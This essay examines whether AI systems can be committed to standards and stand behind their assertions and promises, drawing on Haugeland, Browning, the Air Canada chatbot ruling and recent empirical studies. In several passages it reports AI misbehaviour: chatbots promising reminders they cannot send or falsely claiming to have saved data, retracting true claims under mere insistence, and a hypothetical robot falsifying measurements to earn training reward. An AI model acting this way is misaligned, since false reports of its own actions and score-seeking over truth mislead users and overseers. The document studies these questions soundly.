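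It is harder to tell why the robot looks for faults. Suppose engineers rewarded it in training whenever a triangle closed. It could have earned the reward by finding a slipped tripod or by falsifying the angles, so a closed triangle doesn't show which method it learned. Observers would learn more from a situation that training didn't cover, in which honest work takes longer and the robot has no sign that anyone will check.

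Even then, one failure wouldn't settle whether a machine's commitment is real. Grzankowski and colleagues mention the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. So people who care about getting things right can also miss a violation. It is also unclear how much a situation must differ from a model's training examples to count as new.

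Agüera y Arcas would probably consider the search misguided. He thinks we should stop talking about "fake understanding" until we can distinguish it from the real kind, and that we can understand stable preferences and promise-keeping as forms of consistency. LaMDA said Crete was its favourite island, then that it preferred Crete to Lambda Island because Crete was bigger and more interesting. He calls this bullshit, since LaMDA had never been to an island, but suggests that such bullshit might be indistinguishable from reality if a model kept it consistent.

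That is plausible for a favourite island, because nothing outside LaMDA makes Crete the right answer. It is much less plausible for a standard that things in the world can fail to meet. A robot that shaved the angles of every triangle in the same way would be consistent, but anyone who measured them again could show that its map was wrong.

### Training and upbringing

Developers choose what a model will aim at, but parents also have a large say in what their children care about. Cappelen and Dever point out that we don't usually conclude that the children's goals belong to the parents. They make a similar point about belief. Alex's beliefs are her own, even though she can think that quarks come in three colours only because other people gave those words their meaning, and even though evolution shaped her senses.

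Haugeland has no reason to disagree. On his reading of Heidegger, everyone starts from a situation they did not choose, as the skipper started from a harbour, a family and a debt. A woman raised by surveyors, who learned as a small child not to fudge an angle, may be the most committed surveyor in the country.

Training still differs from upbringing. A child has her own wants from the beginning, so she can resist what her parents teach her. She also learns from consequences they don't control, since a hot stove burns her even if they have told her it is safe. Training can shape all of a model's dispositions, including how readily it questions what it has learned, and much of the correction comes from whoever or whatever scores its answers. This makes the model more likely to end up aiming at high scores.

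This is a reason to suspect particular systems, but it doesn't rule out every trained one. Some training uses tests that a system can't pass by flattery, such as whether a piece of code runs. Some human upbringings also resemble the worst kind of training. If a sect teaches a child to recite its doctrines and punishes her whenever she doubts them, we might hesitate to call them her own convictions until she has had a chance to question them.

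Engineers could also retrain the robot overnight so that it no longer cared whether its triangles closed. But a stroke might do the same to a surveyor, and we would still say she had been committed before it.

A more serious worry is that an instruction might be enough to override the robot's commitment. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), observe that an AI agent's goals come from its user's prompt. A surveyor's tasks similarly come from her client. But if the client tells her to make the triangles close by noon, whatever it takes, she will miss the deadline or resign rather than make up a measurement. If the same instruction makes the robot alter its measured angles, its commitment was to doing what the client wanted.

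### Must the stakes be felt?

It isn't obvious that a robot can lose anything. The functionalist can define a loss as a setback to something else the system works for, such as meeting a deadline. Frankish might reply that a robot has no needs and so has nothing to lose, but people are committed to many things they don't need. The mapping robot even has something at stake in its past. It uses a side of each triangle as the base of the next, so if it fudges one triangle, the error spreads to all the later ones. This is a very modest counterpart of the "enduring whole" that Haugeland thought a reader must care about.

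One could object that none of this hurts the robot. Cappelen and Dever think that things can go badly for someone who feels nothing, since a person's life can go better or worse after death as their projects succeed or fail. They conclude that if ChatGPT wants to answer questions, training it on misinformation would make it worse off, whether or not it was distressed. But the person who died had feelings and cared about the project while alive, so the example shows only that people needn't feel every setback, not that something that has never felt anything can have setbacks.

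People tend to feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against something they believe. Grzankowski and colleagues describe two ways to treat this discomfort. One theory makes it part of what belief is, so that nothing could have beliefs without it. Other theories treat it as a fact about human believers. We similarly have to decide whether the distress a physicist feels when her results won't fit together is part of what understanding is or a fact about human physicists.

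Haugeland's argument gives little reason to include the distress. He needed commitment to explain how things can show that we are wrong, which requires people who keep to a standard but give it up if it fails. If the robot did both without distress, the mountains could show that its map was wrong just as well. Requiring feeling would bring back the hollow-shell argument. It would also leave us with no way to find out whether a machine was committed, since, as Agüera y Arcas says, it is unclear how anyone could test whether feelings are real in something so unlike us.

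### What a computer might still be unable to do

Haugeland's best reply is to the second premise. The five marks use words such as "violation" and "good reason". An engineer can program the robot to measure again whenever the sum is off by more than three arcseconds. But as the search for Vulcan showed, nobody has a rule for when there is good reason to give up a standard, so she can't program the robot to do that in the same way. The list is therefore useful only to someone who can already judge reasons, and a machine that does only what explicit rules specify could never have the fifth mark.

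This reply is much stronger against GOFAI than against trained networks. Nobody has a satisfactory rule for recognising a cat either, but networks learn to do it from examples. Scientists also learn from examples when to distrust a theory, and networks might too. Haugeland's denial was about what computational machines can do, so a machine that learned when to distrust a theory would count against him.

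He might answer that we would be the ones judging whether its reasons were good. McCarthy quotes Haugeland's hunch, from the 1985 book, that "human chauvinism" is built into our concept of intelligence, because it is the only concept we have. The same may be true of a good reason. But Haugeland added that the concept of intelligence could still apply to all manner of creatures, so this doesn't prevent it from applying to a machine.

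Haugeland could also say that the five marks are only symptoms of commitment, and that a machine could show them without the resolve that matters, just as an actor can cough without having a cold. The functionalist will ask what difference the resolve makes. If it makes someone persist longer or judge better, it belongs on the list of marks, and an engineer can try to build a machine that has it. If it makes no difference, Haugeland has to explain how he knows that other people have it.

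### What present systems have

Even if a machine could be committed, there may be no such machine now. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs and desires. They think there is a strong case that models represent the world, but find much weaker evidence for the rest of what having beliefs and desires requires. The evidence for representation includes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A separate program, trained to read the model's internal activity, could then tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent.

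A system can represent what a standard requires without holding anything to that standard. The Othello model also tends to make legal moves, so it has learned something like the game's standards. But it can only produce moves, so it has no way to object when given a game in which a player has cheated.

Goldstein and Levinstein think it is an open question whether models have the stable dispositions to act that desires require. Coding agents break a task into parts, write a program, test it and try again when a test fails, which looks like noticing and repairing mistakes. But each session normally begins with no memory of the last, and training may produce only shallow tendencies that a prompt can easily shift. They think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have desires, because a small change in the wording of a question can change what a model does. They suggest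 two ways to explain this variation if the desires are real. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own goals, or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the behavior in all of them.

Neither suggestion helps much with commitment. An agent that exists for one afternoon could refuse to shave an angle, but it couldn't spend months discovering that large triangles always have an excess. Developers can build systems in which agents leave notes for later agents, but the commitment would then belong to the longer-lived system that included the notes. An agent whose only stable goal was to please its user would be in the same position as Clever Mathematician.

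Grzankowski and colleagues are willing to attribute beliefs and desires to current models in a fairly undemanding sense, but they urge more caution about consciousness, rational deliberation and moral agency, which they think presuppose a more integrated kind of mind. Commitment, as Haugeland describes it, involves some deliberation, because someone has to decide whether to blame the measurement or the standard. So a model might believe that a triangle's angles don't add up and want to finish the map, yet not be committed to getting the triangle right. We would have to see what it does when getting the triangle right interferes with finishing the map.

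## Can a language model stand behind what it says?

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that he could buy a ticket at the ordinary price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, so it refused his. He took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, where it denied liability for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal observed in its 2024 decision that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It ordered the airline to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

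Someone who asserts something is answerable for it, so if others ask how she knows, she has to defend the claim or take it back. Someone who makes a promise is answerable for what she does next. Both are everyday versions of Haugeland's commitment. The chatbot in the Moffatt case was in use before ChatGPT came out and may not have been a language model, but language models raise the same question of who answers for their words.

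### Who is speaking?

In the literal sense, a language model is a very large file of numbers. The same file produces replies in thousands of conversations at once, and usually none of them changes it. It therefore seems odd to hold the file to a promise made in one of those conversations.

A second candidate is the character the model presents. Developers train a model to write as a helpful assistant with a name and a manner, but a user can get the same model to write as a pirate, and she doesn't expect the pirate to keep his promises. The assistant is a steadier character and people do rely on it, but it has no money to pay damages, and in many products it keeps no record of what it promised yesterday.

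The company can pay, and it can correct the system. Sometimes the user answers for what the model says. If a man has a model draft his job application and sends it under his own name, he has made every claim in it about himself. It is also possible that nobody asserts what a model produces, just as nobody asserts a message that appears in a bowl of alphabet soup.

The tribunal decided who should pay Moffatt, but that doesn't settle who told him about the refund. People may have to pay for harm they didn't do themselves, as when a dog bites someone and its owner is liable.

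### Browning's four conditions

Jacob Browning, a philosopher at Baruch College who co-edited *Giving a Damn*, thinks that a language model can't stand behind its words, and that this is one reason it doesn't know what it is talking about. He argues for this in "Intentionality All-Stars Redux", which PhilPeople lists as forthcoming in a collection on communicating with AI. In 1990 Haugeland arranged theories of intentionality on a baseball field, and Browning reuses the field but puts different things at the bases. He explained them in *Unmasking the Fake Minds of Large Language Models*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast.

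Browning starts from Immanuel Kant's question of how our experiences can be about a world that persists without us and can prove us wrong. He takes four conditions from Kant's answer.

1. Formal competence (first base) is a grip on logical structure. To follow "the red box is on the blue cube", a reader has to attach each colour to the right object and get right which one is on top. Browning says that early language models, given a story in which a man bites a dog, almost always turned it round, because dogs bite men far more often in text.
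2. Rationality (second base) means using beliefs to pursue goals, including when circumstances change. Desert ants find their nest by retracing the number of steps they took. When scientists put ants on stilts for the walk home, the ants overshot.
3. Objectivity (shortstop) is a grasp of a world that doesn't depend on language, where objects last and behave predictably.
4. A unified self (third base) lasts over time and takes responsibility for its beliefs and promises.

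Browning is willing to say that models understand in a loose sense, since they are very competent with language. He also allows that an animal can have a lesser kind of intentionality without meeting all four conditions. But he thinks that anything that uses language as well as a person does ought to meet them all.

### Examples that have aged

Browning's favourite example of a model failing comes from a 2022 paper. A model was asked how to get a couch onto a roof without stairs or a pulley, and it suggested inflating the couch so that it would float up. Another suggestion was to lower the couch from a truck bed. Browning adds that models can't handle negation consistently, predict where a billiard ball will end up in a video, or play simple video games.

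These reports are about particular models, and the couch example predates ChatGPT. Models have since improved greatly at reasoning, planning and unfamiliar games, so a failure from 2022 may no longer happen. Even when a failure was real, it is often unclear what it showed. Browning says that the Othello model used a convoluted method to work out the colour of a square, inferring it from the pieces on other squares. But the model's internal activity still tracked the board, so the method matters only if it fails on unusual boards, and a better model might not use it.

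A system could meet the first three conditions by performing well. Browning mentions the view, which goes back to Wilfrid Sellars, that children acquire a logical picture of the world by learning to talk. If a system reasoned validly, pursued its goals flexibly and predicted what objects would do, Browning would have little left to object to on those conditions. His case would depend on the fourth condition, much as Lemelin's depends on the fourth holism.

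### A self that lasts

Kant held that a person can recognise that the world persists only if something about her own mind persists too. A woman who notices that her March bank statement contradicts January's must remember what was on the January one, or she couldn't connect the two.

Browning distinguishes two ways of persisting over time. The first is to keep the same body and what one has learned, as a rat does, which he thinks is enough for a basic kind of self. He grants that a language model might loosely qualify, because it retains what it acquired in training. The second, recognising oneself as the same agent, is more demanding. He jokes that a rat may wake up every morning as a new rat, whereas a person who wakes up wearing a wedding ring has a marriage to honour. Someone who accepts the germ theory of disease likewise has reason to vaccinate her children.

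When someone tells us that something is true, we expect them to go on living as if it were. Browning concludes that "you can't be rational unless you're responsible." He complains that models claim to have read a document they can't open, or promise a reminder that nothing will send. Even if the reminder arrives, he credits the programmer who added the feature, not the model.

Part of this complaint is about memory, which engineers can improve. A system could store each claim it makes, compare new claims with old ones and withdraw any that conflict. But a court's archive also holds every judgment the court has issued, and only the judges stand by them. Rousse, in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, describes what is missing as a unified standpoint from which a subject takes a stand on how things are, assesses whether that stand is true and revises it for reasons. *Why Sampling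 Is Not Choosing* (2026) similarly makes moral responsibility depend on reasons, commitments and the capacity for self-attribution (taking something to be one's own doing).

Browning's argument, then, would still hold if models had better memory, but in a narrower form. It would depend on whether a system treats its earlier claims as its own, so that finding one false gives it a reason to put things right. The system doesn't always have to do this for long. A man with severe amnesia can tell a visitor that the kettle is hot, and pull her hand away when she reaches for it, even if he will have forgotten her by evening. He can stand behind that assertion for as long as it matters, though he would have more trouble standing behind a promise to phone her next week.

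In *Personhood and AI*, Browning (2024) argues that people who regard a language model as a "who" rather than an "it" rely on a Cartesian idea of a person, in which personhood depends on cognitive sophistication and success at common-sense reasoning. He prefers an account in which a person is autonomous, responds to norms and is culpable for what he or she does. He cites language models' dishonesty, inconsistency and offensiveness as evidence that they aren't persons in this sense.

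The account of a person seems right for this purpose, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. People are also dishonest, inconsistent and offensive, and we blame them for this because they are persons. A model's false statements would support Browning only if nothing in the system responded appropriately when someone pointed them out.

### Speaking for somebody else

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for being able to assert, which together demand less than a Kantian self. The first is that a system's outputs have the function of describing how things are. A model trained only to continue text fails this requirement because its function is to produce likely text, whether or not it is true. Further training for correctness, or for sticking to reliable sources, may give its outputs a descriptive function.

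Butlin and Viebahn's second requirement for assertion is that the people a speaker deals with can sanction it, which they think follows from assertion being a social practice governed by norms. For example, if a colleague keeps getting dates wrong, others stop relying on her for dates. In their view, even models with further training don't meet this requirement. One might object that a dying woman can assert that the money is under the floorboards, although she will be dead before anyone looks. They can reply that she is still the kind of being people can sanction, even though in this case it will be too late.

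Their verdict would change if users could sanction a system, but it is hard to say what would count as a sanction. Many products let a user mark a reply as bad, and the company may use those marks in later training. That training changes a future model, possibly months after the conversation in which the user complained. An agent that remembered the complaint, lost access to some task because of it and worked to regain that access would be a much better candidate for a system that users can sanction. Haugeland would still ask whether the agent cared about the dates or only about the access.

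If a chatbot can't assert anything itself, somebody may be asserting something through it. When a press officer reads out a minister's statement, the minister has made the claim. Philosophers call this proxy assertion, and Butlin and Viebahn consider whether people could use AI systems for it. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* groups them with Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, who wrote about machine speech in 2022, as philosophers who assign responsibility for a chatbot's speech to its owner. This view fits the Air Canada ruling. It needs little revision as models improve, since a better press officer still speaks for the minister. The owner would stop being responsible only if the machine could take on responsibility of its own.

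The comparison works less well when the chatbot makes something up. The minister approved the statement, but nobody at Air Canada had approved a 90-day period for claims. The law can hold a company to what its representative appeared to have authority to say. That gives the customer a remedy, but it doesn't show that the company believed or meant what was said. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* raises a different objection, that when people speak, they take on commitments to one another. Whoever had told Moffatt about the refund owed him an explanation. The airline's payment doesn't meet that obligation, because nobody at the airline had been in the conversation.

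### Do the words mean anything?

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye take a more drastic view in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. Some philosophers reply that a speaker can borrow meanings from her community, as in Putnam's example of gold. Others reply that a word's meaning depends only on how the concept it expresses connects with other concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject both replies, though they accept that readers can get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's output. To change their minds, a critic would have to show that a model had the right intentions, and more fluent output wouldn't show that.

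*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) sets a lower bar. An implicit intention to use a word as one's community does may be enough for the word to refer. Ants obviously lack this intention. The paper leaves open whether models have it, but warns against expecting more of them than of children, who can refer to things without any clear idea of their speech community.

Fintan Mallory suggests that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless but have meaning in a kind of make-believe. Kendall Walton's standard example of useful make-believe is the remark that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. Pretending that Italy is a boot helps people find Crotone. In the same way, a traveller might learn when her train leaves by pretending that a chatbot has told her it leaves at six. This explains how she can learn from a chatbot even though there is no speaker. But it fits Moffatt badly, because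 he wasn't pretending when he bought the ticket.

This dispute matters less than it seems to for deciding who is responsible for a claim. A printed timetable is meaningful, but we complain to the railway if it is wrong. So models' outputs could mean what they appear to mean even if the models assert nothing.

In a 2024 article that he describes as Kantian and pragmatist, Reto Gubelmann argues that using language is a way of acting, that acting requires intentions, and that only autonomous organisms can have intentions. He considers a language model a mechanism that serves purposes people gave it, so it doesn't meet this condition. But his title includes the words "for now", because he thinks these models have taken a first step towards shaping themselves and that non-living agents might eventually use language. To accept that a system had done so, he would need evidence that it has ends of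 its own, which better answers to our questions wouldn't provide.

Brandom's test concerns what a speaker does in conversation. *Asymmetric Communication*, the 2026 paper that applies his account to AI, implies that a system would have to join the practice of giving and asking for reasons. This is probably the easiest of these tests for a model to come close to passing, since chatbots already give reasons and retract claims. But they also retract true claims when a user insists otherwise without giving a reason, which means they haven't defended those claims.

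Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, in *Chatting with Bots* (2024), see weighty considerations on both sides. They treat chatbots as "proto-assertors", comparing them to children who are still learning to assert. A two-year-old who announces that the dog has gone out isn't fully answerable for it, but her parents ask where it went and correct her if it is under the table, which helps her become answerable. The comparison is helpful if chatbots are on a similar path. Parents can see a toddler begin to mind being wrong, but people haven't agreed on what the equivalent would look like in a model.

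### Promises that nothing can keep

Recent research has checked the promised reminder more directly than Browning's other examples. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) define an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out. A chatbot that runs only when someone writes to it can't remind anybody at nine tomorrow, so its promise to do so, unlike a broken promise, has failed before nine o'clock comes.

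The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests for the agent to set a reminder ("Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning"), watch for an event, arrange a call from a member of staff, send something later or remember a fact for next time. They also searched public logs of chatbot conversations, but no requests from those logs passed their review, since people mostly ask chatbots for text. About half the final set came from hand-written templates, and most of the rest came from commands to voice assistants.

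They gave the requests to four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B. All four are small by current standards. They tested each model with no tools, with basic tools such as a clock, and with the basic tools plus a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass requests to human staff. In half the runs, the instructions stated what the system could and couldn't do after its reply. The models played either a general assistant or a customer support agent for a fictional utility company. The runs produced 23,440 responses in total.

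Each response got one of eight labels. Three were failures: an empty promise, a false claim to have already done something, and an "unanchored" promise, where the agent had the right tool but didn't use it. Three were good outcomes: using the tool, finishing the job at once, or admitting the system couldn't do it. The seventh label covered refusals of requests the system could have met, and the eighth covered everything else, such as asking what time the user meant.

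When the four models acted as general assistants with no tools and no information about their own limits, they failed in 45.9 per cent of responses. Empty promises accounted for 37.2 percentage points and false claims for the other 8.7. Qwen failed least often, at about 35 per cent, and Ministral most often, at about 60. Tang and colleagues separately tested OpenAI's frontier model GPT-6.1 Sol, which failed in only 4.4 per cent of responses. None of its 5,860 responses contained a false claim, and without tools it usually explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted.

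The figures need some care because GPT-6.1 Sol also helped to label the responses, including its own. The labelling system marked more replies as failures than human annotators did, and if every such disagreement counts in the models' favour, the 45.9 per cent failure rate could be as low as 31.5 per cent. The rate also depends on the mix of requests, since it was 51.7 per cent on the templates but about one in four on the requests from real sources.

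Even so, Browning's example still describes many small models, but it hardly describes a leading model, GPT-6.1 Sol, anymore. The reminder was evidence of how well a model knows its own situation, not of whether it has a self. If empty promises showed that a model had no self, then the fact that GPT-6.1 Sol now makes few of them would suggest that it had mostly acquired one, and this benchmark doesn't support that conclusion.

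### What a scheduler would repair

Developers are partly to blame for a model's empty promises, because they seldom tell it whether it will run again after its reply. When Tang and colleagues added a short paragraph explaining that the system couldn't act between messages, the small models' failure rate without tools fell from 45.9 to 25.0 per cent. The remaining failures are more damaging to those models, because they had been told about the limit. A man who promises to ring at nine, knowing he will be on a plane without a phone, either isn't thinking about what he is promising or doesn't mean it.

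Tools helped in a different way. The small models failed in 14.8 per cent of responses with a scheduler and 28.8 per cent with a memory. In about one response in ten, the systems with a memory claimed to have saved something they hadn't. The models made 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed the scheduler without calling it, and telling them about their situation did not reduce this. Explicit orders to use the tool or admit that the job was impossible cut failures by 40.6 percentage points when there were no tools, but by only 4.4 when there was a scheduler, and the models then refused more reminders that they could have set. Having a second program check each reply and the model rewrite the bad ones worked better, but this only removed the promise and did not make the model set the reminder.

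Engineers can probably fix most of this. A system with a reliable scheduler, trained to use it every time, would send its reminders. That might satisfy Agüera y Arcas, since *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* treats promise-keeping as a form of consistency. But consistency isn't enough for promising, because an alarm clock is also consistent and makes no promises.

Browning's remark that the credit belongs to the programmer doesn't explain the difference, because people also rely on tools that others made. Suppose a woman promises to ring her sister at nine and sets an alarm on her phone. Only she made a promise, which becomes clear if the battery dies in the night and she misses the call. She rings at noon, apologises, asks whether her sister had been waiting, and next time also writes a reminder on her hand. The phone does none of this, and even if it caused the missed call, it isn't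 at fault in the way she is.

*Empty Commitments* couldn't test for anything like this, because every test ended with the agent's first reply and the tools were simulated. A further test could let the agent set a reminder properly and then make the scheduler fail without warning. Researchers could then see whether the agent checked that the reminder had gone out, told the user before she complained, and changed how it set the next one, even when its instructions were to move on to something else. An agent that did all this would show three or four of the marks of commitment towards a promise it had made. If it did so only because its developers had rewarded it for apologising, the user would still have been warned, but the doubt about training would remain.

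Until systems do that, a user who misses her rent because no reminder came has to complain to a company. If she ran a free model on her own laptop, there may be no company that owed her a reminder.

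## Does holding consistent positions amount to commitment?

Holding a consistent position resembles what Haugeland meant by commitment only if the position depends on the facts it describes. Suppose a sign beside a bridge gives the weight limit as 20 tonnes. The clerk in the toll booth repeats that figure when a driver shouts at him, but also when a surveyor shows him a crack in the main beam. The bridge's engineer ignores the shouting too, but she lowers the limit when she sees the crack. On most days the sign, the clerk and the engineer all give the same answer, but only the engineer's answer depends on the state of the bridge.

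Researchers have recently run many experiments on whether language models hold steady positions. Most can't distinguish the engineer from the clerk, and some can't distinguish either from the sign.

### Orderly preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel out any preference for the first one. Since 500 outcomes make nearly 125,000 pairs, a program chose the most informative ones to ask about.

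The researchers then looked for cycles, as when someone prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday, and a holiday to a parrot. A person who chose by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes. The largest models did so in fewer than 1 per cent.

The researchers also checked whether a single scale of value could explain a model's choices. They gave each outcome an average value and a variance, which allows for some inconsistency in the choices. The chance of choosing one of two outcomes depends on the difference between their averages, divided by the square root of the sum of their variances. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the first outcome about 84 per cent of the time. Such a scale predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. When the researchers asked open questions,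 such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". Some of the values are unattractive. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the researchers say it may deny such preferences if asked directly.

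Consistent rankings don't require commitment, since even a kitchen scale never ranks three parcels in a cycle. The researchers sampled the models' choices independently, so a model could not notice that one choice conflicted with another, and it did nothing to keep its choices consistent. The result is therefore strong evidence of consistency but very weak evidence of commitment, which involves noticing a conflict and refusing to accept it.

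Another of their tests seems closer to measuring commitment. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and larger models tended to rank futures with bigger reversals lower. This doesn't establish loyalty to a standard, because the test measured dislike of change whatever the reason. Loyalty to a standard can require changing one's mind, as the engineer would be glad to have done about the bridge.

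### The same question in a different task

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), five models compared 15 countries on six traits, including "better vibes" and higher life expectancy. The models answered each question either on its own or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether the answers differed between each pair of these five settings. They found significant differences in 111 of the 300 tests (37 per cent), when chance alone would have produced about 15.

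A model can reasonably judge Brazil cooler when writing a video blog than when writing a school essay, but life expectancy doesn't depend on what anyone is writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about life expectancy still differed significantly in six of the ten pairs of settings. Some of these differences may involve countries whose figures are very close, and across all the models, answers to factual questions varied less than answers about taste.

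Trhlik and colleagues also repeated the preference test with 50 outcomes. The ranking stayed broadly the same when the setting changed, but the rates at which a model traded one outcome for another typically shifted by a factor of about 2.5. A model that treated one life in some region as worth two lives elsewhere might treat it as worth five when writing something else. A person who cared about treating lives fairly would want to know why their answer had changed.

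Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found large inconsistencies in six models' judgements about flights, apartments and hotels. No single scale of value could reproduce the amounts the models gave. But the models were estimating what somebody else would pay, so the result bears on how well they model other people, not on whether they have values of their own.

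### Do preferred outcomes make a model try harder?

Persisting even when it requires sacrifice is one of the marks of commitment, so it matters whether a model's preferences affect its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first confirmed that the models had orderly preferences, since a scale of value fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94.4 per cent of the others. Then they asked for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each request said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. One version named an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other named one it had ranked low.

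Three other models judged each pair of texts without being told which outcome each text was written for. They picked the text written for the favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated outcome.

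One could read this as integrity, since a good translator doesn't do worse work because she dislikes the charity that will receive the prize. But she would also do her best without being urged to, and the models didn't. When Zhou and Ackerman added a paragraph urging the model to do its best, the judges preferred the resulting text 76.8 per cent of the time.

The result for harmful causes counts against another possible explanation, that the models ignored the sponsor because they took it to be fictional, as many people would. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid such causes. When the prize would go to one, the texts won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with texts written for no cause, and that figure excludes cases where some models refused the task outright. So the models did respond to some outcomes, but not to the ones they had chosen as good. The researchers couldn't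 afford to test the newest and most expensive models, which might behave differently.

Despite this result, a model's preferences may still affect some of what it does. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A preference that shapes a model's advice but not its effort shows much less commitment than the OPERA physicists' months of checking.

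### Talked out of a position

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions before and after other tasks. In some runs, two models debated moral dilemmas and requests that one would refuse and the other would grant. In others, one model spent ten rounds trying to persuade another. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases after a debate, and in 72.7 per cent after another model tried to persuade it with information. The figures for Claude 4 Sonnet were 24.9 and 27.2 per cent.

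In a further set of runs, the models read up to 80,000 words by conservative or progressive authors, with nobody trying to persuade them, and then answered survey questions on topics such as gun control. Grok 4 changed its answers in 27.2 per cent of cases. GPT-5 did so in 13.5 per cent, but in only 1.7 per cent after doing its own web research. The 1.7 per cent figure suggests little of the change in GPT-5's answers to the political questions was random variation.

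The researchers also compared models' stated positions with their actions, for instance by giving the models tools whose use implied taking a side. After debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its actions in 40 per cent of cases, much more often than its stated positions. GPT-5 changed its actions less often than its stated positions. If the stated positions had governed the actions, the two should have changed together.

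These were leading models in 2025, and newer ones may be steadier. But steadiness isn't always better than changing one's mind, and the percentages don't show why a model did either. GPT-5 may sometimes have changed its position in response to a better argument. Claude may have kept its position because its reasons were good, or because its training made it refuse a request whatever anyone said.

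One part of the study comes closer to separating them. For each survey topic, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences in the reading that were most relevant to it. With certain conservative texts, Grok 4 shifted in 90 per cent of cases, both with the full text and with the 200 most relevant sentences removed. The ten most relevant sentences alone were enough to shift it in 76.7 per cent of cases. Almost any text with the right slant seems to have been enough. DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted much less in every version. The method picked out sentences that resembled the topic, so it may have left in general arguments, such as a case for limited government, that support opposing gun control without mentioning guns. Still, a reader who weighed evidence should usually shift less when most of the directly relevant material is gone.

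A cleaner test would use questions with known answers and vary only the quality of the objection. Suppose researchers object to 100 of a model's answers without giving a reason, and to another 100 with good evidence that the answer is wrong. If the model changes 60 answers in each group, it is responding to the contradiction and not to the evidence. If it changes none, it resembles the clerk. If it changes 5 answers after the bare objections and 80 after the evidence, it is behaving like the engineer. The researchers should also try bad arguments that sound scholarly, since a model may have learned to yield to anything that resembles evidence.

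Single conversations provide much weaker evidence. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a commercial chatbot that told a user in October 2024 that it was 3:47 p.m. in Tokyo. When the user pointed out that it had no access to the current time, the chatbot agreed and apologised. The correction was right, and the user had given a good reason for it. But that reason already applied before the chatbot answered, and it apparently did not detect the problem until the user raised it. Chatbots also withdraw true statements when users merely insist, so this apology doesn't show that the user's reason prompted the correction.

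### "But I don't believe that"

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly say, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves could be true, since it often rains without our knowing. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the speaker denies a belief she has just presented herself as having. The conflict disappears if she is only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet.

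Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models grasp that it is odd to assert something and deny believing it. They told each model that a person called Robin had sincerely said a sentence such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that," and asked whether it made sense. Nearly all the models accepted the 200 sentences of this kind less often than ordinary sentences and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. When Robin was reading the first half from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 40 percentage points, or by 53 when the models reasoned before answering. The same change made far less difference to ordinary sentences, so the models weren't just reacting to a familiar string of words.

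The researchers then described twelve situations that Robin might be in. In one, engineers' evidence shows that a glass skywalk is safe, but she doesn't believe it. They asked the models how likely she was to say various things in each situation. Separately, they told the models what she had said and asked which situation she was probably in. Most models treated "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that" as something Robin wouldn't say in the skywalk case. But when told she had said it, they considered the skywalk case a likely explanation. With reasoning turned on, the models accepted between 27 and 58 per cent of the situations they had earlier ruled out, depending on the model family.

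Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned Moore's paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. In several models, most of the written reasoning mentioned Moore by name. People might show a similar mismatch between how they choose their words and how they interpret other people's, so the mismatch isn't strong evidence of a failure specific to machines.

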